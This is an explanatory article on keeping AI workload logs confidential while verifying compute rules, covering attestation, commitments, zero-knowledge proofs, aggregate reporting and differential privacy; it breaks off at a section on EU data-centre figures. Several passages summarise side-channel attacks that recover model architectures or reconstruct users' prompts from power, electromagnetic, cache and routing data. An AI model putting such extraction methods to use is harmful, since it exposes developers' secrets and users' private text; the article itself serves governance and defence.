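# Confidentiality of AI workload logs and privacy-preserving compute reporting

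## What AI workload logs are and why anyone wants to check them

An AI workload log is a record of what a set of AI chips did over some period. Some logs contain little more than the number of chips and the hours they ran, while full logs include the code, the training data and the finished model. Governments and treaty negotiators care about these logs because rules on advanced AI very often govern the use of large numbers of chips, for example by capping the size of a training run or requiring developers to test a model before releasing it widely. To check whether a developer followed such a rule, an outsider needs evidence of what thousands of chips did over months, which the developer counts among its most valuable secrets.

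Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, draw on the history of arms control to examine this conflict. They observe that avoiding leaks of security secrets was politically crucial to earlier inspection regimes, and that the AI industry has much worth stealing: model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), algorithms, training data and users' data. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, had already listed privacy-preserving workload monitoring as a way to give governments sight of AI development, and leaks of strategic and commercial information as a risk of governing AI through its hardware. They start from chips because chips are physical objects and large-scale training needs thousands of them, usually in data centres that draw a great deal of power, whereas data,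 algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to monitor.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) makes the stronger claim that almost any rule meant to slow AI development needs verified records of compute use, even if the rule never mentions compute. Suppose a company must wait some months before using a new model internally. An auditor can check this only by establishing that none of the company's internal workloads runs the model, which requires an account of all the workloads. The argument seems right for large-scale activity, but it is weaker for dangerous work that needs few chips. Baker and colleagues mostly leave such work out of their scope, partly because methods built on sampling and approximation struggle to tell a small violation from noise.

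Some developers have begun to volunteer a little information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the company's own figures on how it divides its compute and a plan to embed outside evaluators who would see much of what its internal risk teams see. A rival state would probably want more than a company's own claims. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) treat verification as a way for each country to gain confidence that the other is upholding a shared commitment.

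### The levels of a log

The least detailed level is a register of chips owned. Outsiders can estimate chip ownership without any log, and the research group Epoch AI publishes such estimates. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) warns that the compute a developer uses is not the same as the compute it owns, since some developers mainly rent from cloud companies. Even when a developer owns its chips, the register shows only what they could have done.

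A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. A verifier can use the total number of chip-hours to estimate how much arithmetic the chips performed, but not to tell whether they were used to train a new model or answer customers' questions.

Power and network totals help with that, and operators already collect them for their own purposes. The chipmaker NVIDIA offers a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, that gathers power draw, utilisation, memory bandwidth and the health of the links between chips. A verifier may prefer its own instruments. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used an external coil to record the current supplied to a GPU, the most common kind of AI chip, for 23.4 hours. During that time the GPU idled, trained models and ran inference, which means using a finished model to produce answers. A statistical model fitted only to the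 idle and inference periods flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows containing training, including training disguised in any of five ways. However, if the operator secretly trains during the reference recording, the monitor can miss later training. For network traffic, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes putting a device on every link between a data centre and the outside world to capture everything that enters or leaves.

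Job records describe individual pieces of work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes what a company's database of them might hold. For a research job, the fields include the owner, the type of chip, the time window, the GPU-hours, the code and datasets, and pointers to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. In one invented row, a user called "mchen" uses 96,000 GPU-hours to run a training script on a dataset called "web-mix-v9". For work done for customers, the fields include the customer's access key, the model, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, unless the customer has a no-retention agreement, the transcript.

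The operation trace is the level below the job. It records which small programs ran on a chip and in what order, what the chips sent one another, and what intermediate results they produced. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis. The most detailed level contains the training code, the data and the weights. A verifier needs direct or indirect access to these when the rule concerns content, such as a limit on the use of weapons data or a requirement that a model pass a test for dangerous capabilities.

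How detailed the logs need to be depends on both the rule being checked and whether the verifier can trust the reported totals. In principle, a verifier could check a cap on training compute using only total chip-hours, if it could trust that figure. Much of the demand for more detailed records, such as job records and operation traces, arises because they provide evidence that the total is correct.

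### Training compute and what a threshold is for

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For a standard language model a common estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters (the weights) and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from a simple count. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, at roughly double the cost, which adds another 4. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N has to mean the parameters in use.

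The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models describe this architecture-based method and a hardware-based one, which multiplies the number of chips by how long they ran and the speed they achieved. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives worked examples of both. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the formula. Another model, trained for 370,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s, took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, or half the chip's rated peak. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 5.7 million chip-hours, or roughly 2,600 chips running for three months. Because the two methods use different evidence, a verifier who has both kinds can check one estimate against the other.

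A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or limit applies, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the EU AI Act. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) regard it as a filter that can pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models for closer scrutiny, because developers can estimate training compute before a run begins and it correlates with cost and, imperfectly, with ability. They acknowledge that the link between ability and compute in the main training phase has weakened as developers use more compute for reasoning at answer time and for generating synthetic data. This makes the log harder to keep, because a record of the main training run alone would miss a growing part of the computation behind a model's abilities.

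### Why a check at start-up is not enough

Chips can already produce a signed statement of their identity and the software they have loaded that others can verify, which is called attestation. As O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, the chip signs with a private key that never leaves it, and the verifier uses the matching public key to confirm that the signature came from that private key. To attest to software, a trusted component measures the application, signs the measurement and sends it off for checking, as in *EnclaveX* (2026). NVIDIA's service runs a similar check on firmware and configuration, daily or on demand, and returns a pass or a fail.

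When a chip passes a check of its hardware and firmware, the verifier knows that the chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered. The verifier still doesn't know what the chip is used for afterward, because the same chip with the same firmware can serve a chatbot or train a forbidden model.

Extending attestation to cover the training program is of limited help, because the same program can train on one trillion tokens or ten. There is also a security problem, because load-time checks confirm that a GPU program arrives on the chip unmodified but offer limited guarantees about its behaviour once it is running (*WarpGuard*, 2026). An attacker can hijack a loaded program through a memory error, or swap one harmless program for another, without leaving a trace in the GPU's attestation record. Earlier work by Kil and colleagues, cited in *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), argued that practical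 attestation must deal with a system's changing properties at run time as well as its state at boot. A limit on training compute applies to a total that builds up over weeks or months, so checking it requires a record kept throughout that period. Attestation can still be used to verify the software that keeps the record.

### Accuracy, coverage and disclosure

In terms borrowed from computer security, the prover runs the chips and must show that it followed a rule, and the verifier checks the prover's claims. The prover may be a company or a state, and the verifier may be a regulator, a treaty body or another state. A prudent verifier assumes that the prover is capable and unwilling to cooperate. For example, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) assumes that the prover controls the machines' workload, number formats, clock speeds and idle states, while the verifier has only a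 power meter that it trusts.

Any report from a prover to a verifier raises three separate questions. Accuracy is whether the events in the report happened as described. Coverage is whether the report leaves anything out. Disclosure is what the verifier learns from the report beyond whether the prover complied.

Accurate logs can still have poor coverage. A company with two data centres, for example, might file a flawless record of one and leave out the other. O'Gara and colleagues warn of this kind of selective reporting, and Baker and colleagues divide coverage into accounting for all the use of known data centres and establishing that no hidden ones exist. Coverage can also be checked without checking accuracy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* uses a power meter to bound how much undeclared work could fit beside the declared work, but its analysis has to assume that the declared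 work really ran, because the meter cannot confirm it. Accuracy and coverage should not be averaged because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a prover who wants to avoid detection will cheat wherever detection is least likely. A system with excellent accuracy and poor coverage is therefore roughly as good as its coverage.

Both are hard to prove without disclosing confidential information, coverage especially. To show that nothing is missing, a prover has to account even for work the rule does not apply to, including unreleased research and customers' private requests. O'Gara and colleagues mention the risk to trade secrets and the danger that governments would use the same tools for surveillance.

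### The cryptographic tools

A hash is a short value that a computer calculates from a file of any size. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same one. Someone who wrote down the hash of a 400-page contract last year can check whether the text has changed by calculating the hash again and comparing the two.

A commitment fixes a record without revealing it, like a prediction handed to a friend in a sealed envelope before a match. The prover often hashes the record together with a long random number and gives the verifier the result. Without the random number, the verifier could hash every plausible total of chip-hours until one matched. A prover can still commit to a false record, so the fine-tuning audit in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) has two steps. Matching hashes show that nobody altered the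 stored data, and recomputing parts of the training shows whether the provider did the work honestly.

A Merkle root is a single commitment to a long list of records. The prover hashes every record, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. To prove later that a given record was on the list, the prover shows that record and the neighbouring hash from each round of pairing. For a list of about a million records, that means showing twenty hashes, without revealing the other records. The root does not cover records that the prover left off the list.

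A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a chip that keeps data secret while the data is being used and can provide evidence of which software it is running. It works somewhat like a shop's card terminal, where the customer types a PIN and the shopkeeper sees only that the payment went through. As with the terminal, everyone who relies on a TEE has to trust whoever built it.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. For example, you can prove to a colour-blind friend that two balls, which look identical to him, are different colours without revealing which is red and which is green. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and you say whether he swapped them. Someone who was guessing would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times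 in a row, so twenty correct answers convince him that the colours differ. The same kind of proof can be applied to an AI model's computation. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. The company suggests that such proofs could help to check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

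## What a log gives away about a model and its developer

How much protection a log needs depends on what a knowledgeable reader could work out from it. Such a reader knows how developers usually build language models, follows what they publish, and can combine figures that look harmless on their own.

### Totals, model size and training data

Meta's Llama 3.1 makes a good test case because Meta published details that many developers keep secret. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the largest version has 405 billion parameters and a training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose Meta had released those two figures but not the amount of training data. Rearranging C ≈ 6ND gives

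D ≈ C ÷ 6N = (3.8 × 10²⁵) ÷ (6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.56 × 10¹³

or about 15.6 trillion tokens. On its own, the compute total fixes only the product of parameters and tokens, so it fits a large model with little data as well as a small model with a lot. Once a reader learns either number, perhaps from a leak or a product announcement, the total supplies the other. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, the formula leaves the full size unknown. The total also has to belong to a single training run. A company's total for a quarter mixes that run with experiments, failed attempts and customers' requests.

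A reader can sometimes estimate a model's size and number of training tokens from the compute total alone. Before choosing its model's size, Meta trained many small models and fitted a curve relating the compute budget to the best number of training tokens. At 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the curve gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, very close to what Meta built. A competitor with a similar curve could have made a good guess at both numbers from the total.

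This method fails when a developer deliberately trains a small model on far more data than such a curve indicates, which makes the finished model cheaper to run. *UberWeb* (2026) lists Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 8 billion parameters, 36 trillion training tokens and a total of 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scaling Meta's curve down to that total would suggest roughly 90 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, both off by more than a factor of ten.

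A reader can learn the same things from chip-hours by first converting them to FLOP. In the main phase of training, Meta ran 16,384 chips at about 400 trillion operations per second each. At that speed, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 26 million chip-hours, or 67 days. A reader who has only the chip-hours must guess the speed, but Meta's stayed between 380 and 430 trillion in every configuration it reported, so the guess need not be far off. A report that includes both chip-hours and FLOP removes the guesswork, but it also discloses how efficiently the developer uses its chips, which a reader can work out by dividing FLOP by chip-hours. Meta achieved around 40% of the theoretical maximum. Competitors would like to know that figure, since a developer that gets more out of each chip can train the same model for less.

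### Power records and the training calendar

During training, thousands of chips compute together and pause about once a second to exchange results, so the power draw of the whole building rises and falls at the same rate. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used this rhythm to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They worked with simulated power readings, so performance at a real facility could be worse. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested real hardware. They used a probe on a single NVIDIA H200 to record 930 five-second samples of the current supplied to it while it ran 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models that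 were not in its training data.

A verifier wants this information, but any other reader can also use it to tell when each of the developer's large training runs began, how long it lasted and whether it stopped early. The rhythm reveals a little more, because its period depends on the model's size, the amount of data per step and how the developer divides the work among chips. A reader who already knows some of these can narrow down the rest.

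### Job records and research plans

Job records add purpose and sequence, and Meta's account of its own preparations shows how a reader could interpret them. To fit its curve, Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. In a job database these would appear as a dense group of small runs at a few fixed budgets, with the model size varying at each budget. A reader who recognised the pattern would know that the developer was choosing the size of a much larger model, and could expect a big reservation of chips to follow. (Meta's final run used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of these experiments.)

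The tests of new datasets would be just as recognisable. To test one, Meta took an 8-billion-parameter model halfway through its training and continued on 40 billion tokens, giving the new dataset a weight of 30%. If several jobs started from the same half-trained model, ran for the same length and differed only in the dataset, the log would show which data the developer was considering. Even the dataset name "web-mix-v9", in the job record that Dean and Larsen invented, implies eight earlier versions. Abandoned work may be the most valuable part of such a database, since companies rarely publish it and a competitor could avoid repeating it.

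Replacing the names with codes would give only limited protection, because the log would still show each job's size, timing and resource use. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) describe classifiers from 2022 that distinguished ten model architectures with 95% accuracy, using measurements from a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs at MIT. They caution that the accuracy might not carry over to a commercial data centre, because researchers mostly generated the labelled examples themselves, on a few hardware configurations.

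### Operation traces and model architecture

An operation trace reveals most of a model's design. Language models spend most of their compute multiplying matrices, and the dimensions of those matrices largely determine the architecture. Each layer of Meta's largest model has three feed-forward matrices of 16,384 by 53,248. It also has four matrices for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others: two of 16,384 by 16,384 and two of 16,384 by 1,024. Together, these matrices contain 3.19 billion parameters per layer. The trace would show the same pattern 126 times, and the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back add about 4 billion parameters, for a total of roughly 406 billion. A reader could therefore calculate the parameter count from the trace alone, and could calculate the amount of training data by multiplying the number of training steps by the number of tokens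 in each.

A single chip's trace would be harder to interpret. Meta split its matrices across 8 chips, divided the layers into 16 stages, and ran 128 copies of that arrangement in parallel (8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 chips). One chip's trace would show only slices of the matrices, and a reader would need the traffic between chips to see how the slices fit together. That traffic would also reveal the arrangement, which takes considerable engineering to get right.

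Researchers have recovered model structure from much poorer evidence than a full trace, using side channels, which are physical or timing effects that a computation produces by accident. Before 2025 most of the targets were image-recognition networks, and the results are now mainly of historical interest. Many attacks started from memory traffic. Each layer writes its output to memory and the next layer reads it back, so the sizes of these blocks give clues to the sizes of the layers. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an early attack of this kind that worked even though the contents of memory were encrypted. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) extended the approach to an NVIDIA GPU, and *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) reports full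 recovery of four well-known image networks. Maia, Xiao and colleagues used a GPU's magnetic emissions instead in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*.

More recent experiments have studied transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) recorded the power draw and temperature of a data-centre GPU seven times a second for two minutes while it ran a model. They made 100 recordings per model, trained a classifier on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. For transformers they had built, the classifier always identified the number of attention heads, and it got the number of layers right 96% to 100% of the time. For eight published language models, it picked the right family 89% of the time on average. This is good evidence that power readings can distinguish between known models. However, the classifier only had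 to choose among designs it had already seen, and the largest had about 3 billion parameters, so the result is only weak evidence that power readings can reveal the architecture of a new model with hundreds of billions of parameters running on thousands of chips.

In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) report extracting a network's complete architecture from several metres away by using an antenna to pick up a GPU's electromagnetic emissions. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* reports an accuracy of up to 97.6% for the layer structure.

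How much a log discloses depends on how finely it records events. A trace of operations would disclose more than these researchers' measurements did, because it has none of the noise they had to overcome. A log of a whole building's average hourly power would disclose much less, because averaging removes the variation that the classifiers rely on. Logs between these extremes are the difficult cases. Chaudhuri and colleagues used a standard NVIDIA monitoring tool that needs no administrator rights, and a verifier might well ask for the same readings. When they reported the problem, NVIDIA answered that operators should disable this telemetry for more security-sensitive uses.

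Hardware measurements may also reveal something about the training data. *TranScope* (2026) compares more than 290 hardware counters, along with energy and power, as language models process text. The readings differ between text similar to the training data and unfamiliar text. In principle, someone with detailed counters could use this difference to test whether a developer had trained on a particular collection of documents. The evidence includes BERT, a much smaller and older type of language model, so it is unclear how well such a test would work on current models.

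### Inference records and customers' data

Deleting customers' transcripts from the inference records removes the most obvious risk, but the remaining data can still disclose a good deal. Token counts show how much each customer buys and when demand is growing, which is commercially useful information. Timing can disclose even more. McDonald and Bar Or's Whisper Leak attack, which *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) summarises, infers the topic of a prompt from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets that carry the answer to the user.

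Low-level traces can be used to reconstruct the deleted text almost completely. When a language model processes a token, it reads that token's entry in a table, and each entry sits at a particular place in memory. *I Know What You Said* (2025) describes an attack that tracks these reads through the processor's cache, on models running on a user's own machine. The reconstructed answers were on average 94.8% similar to the originals, measured by the edits needed to turn one into the other. The reconstructed prompts scored 98.0% for similarity in meaning.

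In a mixture-of-experts model, the choice of which parameters handle a token depends partly on the token, so a record of those choices can reveal the text. Gargiulo and Kulp cite two studies that reconstructed users' text this way, by Ding and colleagues (2025) and by Nuriyev and Kulp (2026). It would be a mistake to treat expert choices as anonymous, even though an engineer might regard them as routine performance data and a verifier might ask for them to check that the declared model ran.

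Coarser signals give away less. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) studied an NVIDIA chip that several customers can share in separate partitions. The chip moves frequently used data closer to the processor, and one customer's activity delays the moves made for another. By timing these delays, they could tell which language model a neighbour was running about 90% of the time and estimate the number of tokens it processed to within 4.6 on average. NVIDIA replied that the leakage was coarse-grained and that it did not consider this a security issue. That description seems fair for the data about prompts, since a prompt's length rarely matters much, but the identity of an unreleased model could matter a great deal.

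### How the harm depends on the recipient

A developer's own regulator does not build models, so it could do little direct damage by knowing a model's architecture. Customers' data is the greater worry, because inference records would let officials see what journalists, lawyers or political opponents had asked a chatbot. Better security would not remove this risk, because the officials would have legitimate access to the records.

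A competitor could use job records and traces to save money on experiments. The exact parameter count is probably worth less than developers' secrecy about it suggests. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that small shifts in the balance between model size and data hardly affect performance at large compute budgets. A capable competitor could find a similar balance through its own experiments. Data mixtures, failed ideas and the methods that keep thousands of chips busy would be harder to reproduce.

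A rival state could pass all of this to its own companies. It could also use the records to judge how far ahead its opponent is or to plan sabotage. Under a treaty, the rival may be the verifier and would then receive whatever the agreement requires developers to hand over. Domestic confidentiality law offers little reassurance in that case.

A thief who copied the regulator's files could get the records of several companies at once, would have no duty to keep them confidential, and could sell them to a competitor or a foreign government. The files could also help attackers fool the models, for example by altering an image so that a network misidentifies it. In the 2019 experiments on an NVIDIA GPU, targeted attacks succeeded 75.9% of the time when the attacker knew the architecture, compared with 14.6% to 25.5% otherwise. Chaudhuri and colleagues averaged a 93% success rate against two image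 models after reconstructing their architectures. Both results come from image networks, so attackers may not gain as much against a large language model.

Baker and colleagues also distinguish between declaring which chips a party owns and declaring how it uses them. Declarations of use would include weights, training and usage data, and code. Anyone who obtained the weights and algorithms would immediately have something of economic and perhaps strategic value, while a list of data centres would give them no comparable immediate benefit. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy could use such a list to choose military targets, but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same danger. They add that deterrence and physical shielding could reduce the risk.

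Their ranking seems right, although disclosing ownership is not entirely harmless. Sastry and colleagues suggest using public information about compute to estimate what AI developers can do, and a rival could make the same estimate. For instance, 16,384 chips running at Meta's speed could perform at most about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Declarations of use also vary widely in sensitivity, because they need not contain weights or code. One that gives only a compute total is far closer in sensitivity to a list of chips than to a copy of the model.

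### Are detailed logs too dangerous to share?

Developers who refuse to share detailed logs could defend themselves with the following argument:

1. Detailed logs contain valuable secrets, or let a reader infer them.
2. The people who could exploit those secrets cannot easily get them elsewhere.
3. Giving the logs to a verifier would put them within those people's reach.
4. The resulting harm would outweigh the benefit of verification, and no safer way of checking would do the job.
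5. Therefore, developers should not share detailed logs with a verifier.

The evidence that logs contain valuable secrets is strong for operation traces, job records and anything that includes weights or prompts. It is much weaker for chip registers and compute totals, which usually reveal something about a model's design only when combined with another fact. A developer who uses the argument to withhold every level of the log is applying evidence about the most detailed levels to all of them.

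Outsiders already know some of this, which counts against the second premise. Epoch AI's estimates of chip ownership are public, and so is Meta's account of how it built Llama. Developers who rent their chips also reveal a good deal to the cloud company. Heim and colleagues found, partly through interviews with six commercial providers, that such companies already collect billing records, power use and network traffic, and sometimes data on how busy each chip is, but typically cannot inspect or keep customers' code and data. So the objection works for the less detailed levels and largely fails for the rest. Even where outsiders have an estimate, a competitor would find a verified figure more useful than one with a wide margin of error.

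The risk that a shared log will reach a competitor or a thief depends on how it is shared. Gauci, in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, distinguishes public disclosure from confidential disclosure to an authority legally bound to keep the information secret. Worries about reverse engineering apply mainly to public disclosure. Gauci, writing about the EU AI Act, also warns that a company can often delay or block scrutiny merely by claiming a trade secret. This is a serious objection, because the company making the claim is usually the only party able to judge it and benefits if nobody looks. Still, a legal duty does not stop a hacker and may do little to deter a rival state, so the third premise still partly holds.

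Gauci proposes requiring companies to demonstrate a specific and proportionate harm from disclosure. If this test were applied to each field of a log separately, the results would vary widely. A developer could easily show harm from releasing matrix dimensions or expert choices, but would find it harder to show harm from releasing the chip-hours of a data centre that runs hundreds of unrelated jobs.

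The fourth premise is the weakest because it assumes that a verifier must receive a readable copy of the logs to check anything. Baker and colleagues, for example, propose a computer cluster that would take in large amounts of secret data and output little more than whether the developer complied. Both sides could confirm that the cluster was secure. If an arrangement like this works, the argument supports withholding raw copies of the logs but not refusing an inspection.

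## Reporting only totals and the choice of how coarse to be

The simplest way to avoid giving a verifier a readable copy of the logs is to send it only totals. An aggregate report gives sums or ranges over many chips, runs or weeks and leaves out the individual records. A company might report that its chips ran for 40 million hours last quarter without listing any of the jobs. Aggregate reporting needs no cryptography or special hardware. The difficulty is choosing totals coarse enough that a reader can't work back to a single company or training run, but fine enough that the verifier can tell whether anyone broke the rule.

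### The settings of an aggregate report

The time window determines which events a total combines. A weekly total shows roughly when a large training run began and ended, much as a power record does. An annual total hides this, but the verifier may then learn of a violation more than a year after it happened.

Grouping chips or sites has a similar effect. Separate figures for each data centre let a reader see where the largest cluster is, and a single figure for the whole company doesn't. But if a rule caps individual training runs, a company-wide total supports only a one-sided check. When a company's entire computation for a year comes to less than 10²⁵ FLOP, no run that it started and finished in that year can have exceeded 10²⁵. When the total is higher, the verifier learns nothing about any particular run. The check is still useful for clearing small companies. At the rated peak speed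 of the H100s in the European Commission's method described earlier, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 2.8 million chip-hours, so a company with fewer than about 320 of those chips could not get there in a year. (A faster number format would lower that figure.)

A report can also give a range instead of an exact value, such as "between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP". This makes it harder to guess a model's size from its compute total. The best size for a model grows roughly with the square root of its training compute, so a tenfold range in compute leaves about a threefold range in size.

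The coarsest report is a yes-or-no answer to whether a total is above a threshold. A single answer discloses very little, but a regulator could learn much more by asking repeatedly. If it asked about thresholds between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, each time picking the midpoint of the remaining range on a logarithmic scale, it would know the total to within about 4% after seven answers. If it asked about the same threshold every week, the week in which the answer changed from no to yes would show how fast the run had been going. A scheme based on yes-or-no answers therefore needs a limit on the number of questions.

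Finally, someone can add random noise to a total before releasing it. Whether this makes sense depends on who receives the total. A regulator checking compliance needs an accurate figure from each company, since a company slightly over the threshold could otherwise blame the noise. A published sum for the whole industry doesn't need to be as accurate, so the regulator could collect exact figures and publish a much coarser sum. The published sum needs more protection because competitors can read it and know their own contributions to it.

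### When a total exposes one company

A competitor can subtract its own contribution from a published total to get the combined figure for everyone else. Statistical offices have long faced this problem with sales and production figures, and many use a test called the p% rule to decide whether a total is safe to publish.

Let T be the total, and x₁ and x₂ the two largest contributions. The second-largest company is in the best position to estimate the largest one's figure, because it has the most to subtract. Its estimate is T − x₂, which is too high by the combined contributions of all the smaller companies, T − x₁ − x₂. Under the p% rule, the total is unsafe if this error is less than p% of the largest contribution:

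T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) · x₁

For example, if p is 20 and four companies used 50, 35, 8 and 7 million chip-hours, the total is 100 million. The second company can subtract its own 35 million and estimate the largest company's use at 65 million, which is 15 million too high. The rule requires an error of at least 10 million (20% of 50 million), so the total passes. If the companies instead used 60, 30, 6 and 4 million, the second company's estimate would be 70 million. That is only 10 million too high, and the rule requires 12 million, so the total fails. Both totals are 100 million and come from four companies, so whoever decides what to publish has to look at the individual figures.

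Even a total that passes the rule discloses some information. If the second company in the passing example knows that p is 20, it can infer that its estimate of 65 is at least 20% too high, so the largest company's contribution is at most 65 ÷ 1.2, or about 54. Statistical offices often keep p secret for this reason. The rule also assumes that competitors don't share their figures. If the second and third companies did, their estimate would be 57, an error of 14%, which is below the required 20%.

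A total with only two contributors always fails the rule, because nothing remains after subtracting both. Totals for frontier training would probably fail often too, since a few developers do most of it and their shares are likely to be very unequal. Totaling over a longer period wouldn't help much if the same company dominated throughout. The regulator could widen the category to include more companies, publish a range, or publish nothing.

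### Subtracting one report from another

Two totals can each pass the p% rule and still reveal a company's use when a reader compares them. Suppose the four companies with 50, 35, 8 and 7 million chip-hours report again the following quarter, and a fifth company joins them, bringing the total from 100 million to 112 million. If the original four companies' use has barely changed, a reader can estimate the newcomer's at about 12 million, even though the new total easily passes the rule.

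The same method, known as differencing, works across places and periods. If a company reports one total for all its data centres and another for all those outside Ireland, anyone can subtract to find the Irish figure, which may belong to a single building. A total for January to July minus a total for January to June gives the figure for July. Readers can also combine totals with public information. If one developer announces in March that it has started a large run, a jump in the industry total that month gives a rough idea of the run's size. A regulator can test for the subtractions it foresees, but it can't list everything that readers may already know.

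### What differential privacy would do to a four-company total

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that holds whatever else a reader knows. The publisher adds enough random noise to the result that including or removing any one contributor changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. At ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7.

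For a sum, the usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero, with scale

b = Δ ÷ ε

where Δ is the most that any single contributor could add to the sum. The publisher has to fix Δ in advance, without looking at the data. In the example of four companies and a total of 100, a reasonable cap might be 60. At ε = 1 the scale is then also 60, and half the time the published figure would miss the true total by more than 41. It could easily come out at 40 or 160, and occasionally below zero.

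A looser guarantee gives a more accurate figure but very little protection. At ε = 10 the typical error falls to about 4, but a given result could be up to 22,000 times as likely with a company included as without it. No other way of adding noise would avoid this tradeoff, because the largest company accounts for half or more of the total, and any figure close to the truth must change visibly when that company is removed. With 1,000 companies and a total of 25,000, the noise added at ε = 1 would typically cause an error of less than 0.2%.

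Differential privacy is more promising for protecting customers. A company could add enough noise to hide any one customer's requests and still report its own total almost exactly, because each customer contributes so little. But repeated reports would weaken the guarantee because their values of ε add up, so twelve monthly reports at ε = 1 provide only as much protection as one report at ε = 12.

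### What cloud providers can already report

When developers rent chips, their cloud provider holds much of the data needed for an aggregate report. Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that providers could use this data to determine what type of work a customer did, such as large-scale training or inference, and how much compute it used. The amount of compute is easier to determine, because an invoice records how many chips of which type the customer rented and for how long, which is enough to set an upper limit on the number of operations.

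To identify the type of work, a provider would combine billing records with basic technical data on how the customer used the hardware. Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably develop such techniques, but left open how to make them robust against customers who try to evade them. They also concluded that, without access to the customer's code and data, a provider could not establish what data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

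Later experiments support the more optimistic half of this assessment. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier could tell training from inference, although it relied on a current probe that records far more detail than an invoice. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* cites another 2026 study, by Rahman and Tajdari, in which existing classifiers lost accuracy on disguised workloads. Provider data is therefore good evidence of what customers are running, but much weaker if they are trying to hide it. Power readings are also a weak check on the amount of computation. In the worst case measured on NVIDIA A100 chips, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* found that a power meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. Further restrictions and checks could reduce this to about 6%.

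Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, began to give providers in the United States a reporting role. It directed the government to make providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the records to domestic customers above a compute threshold. Under such a scheme, the provider keeps the detailed records, and the government learns only about the few customers who exceed the threshold.

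The arrangement works best when the provider has no stake in the result, but several leading AI companies run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with a cloud company. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to a company's internal use of its own chips. This closes a loophole in principle, but the company would then be both the record-keeper and the prover.

### The dispute over Europe's data-centre figures

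The European Union already collects detailed figures on energy and water use from data centres and publishes only aggregates. The scheme does not measure training compute, but it covers the buildings that house AI chips and raises much the same arguments about secrecy.

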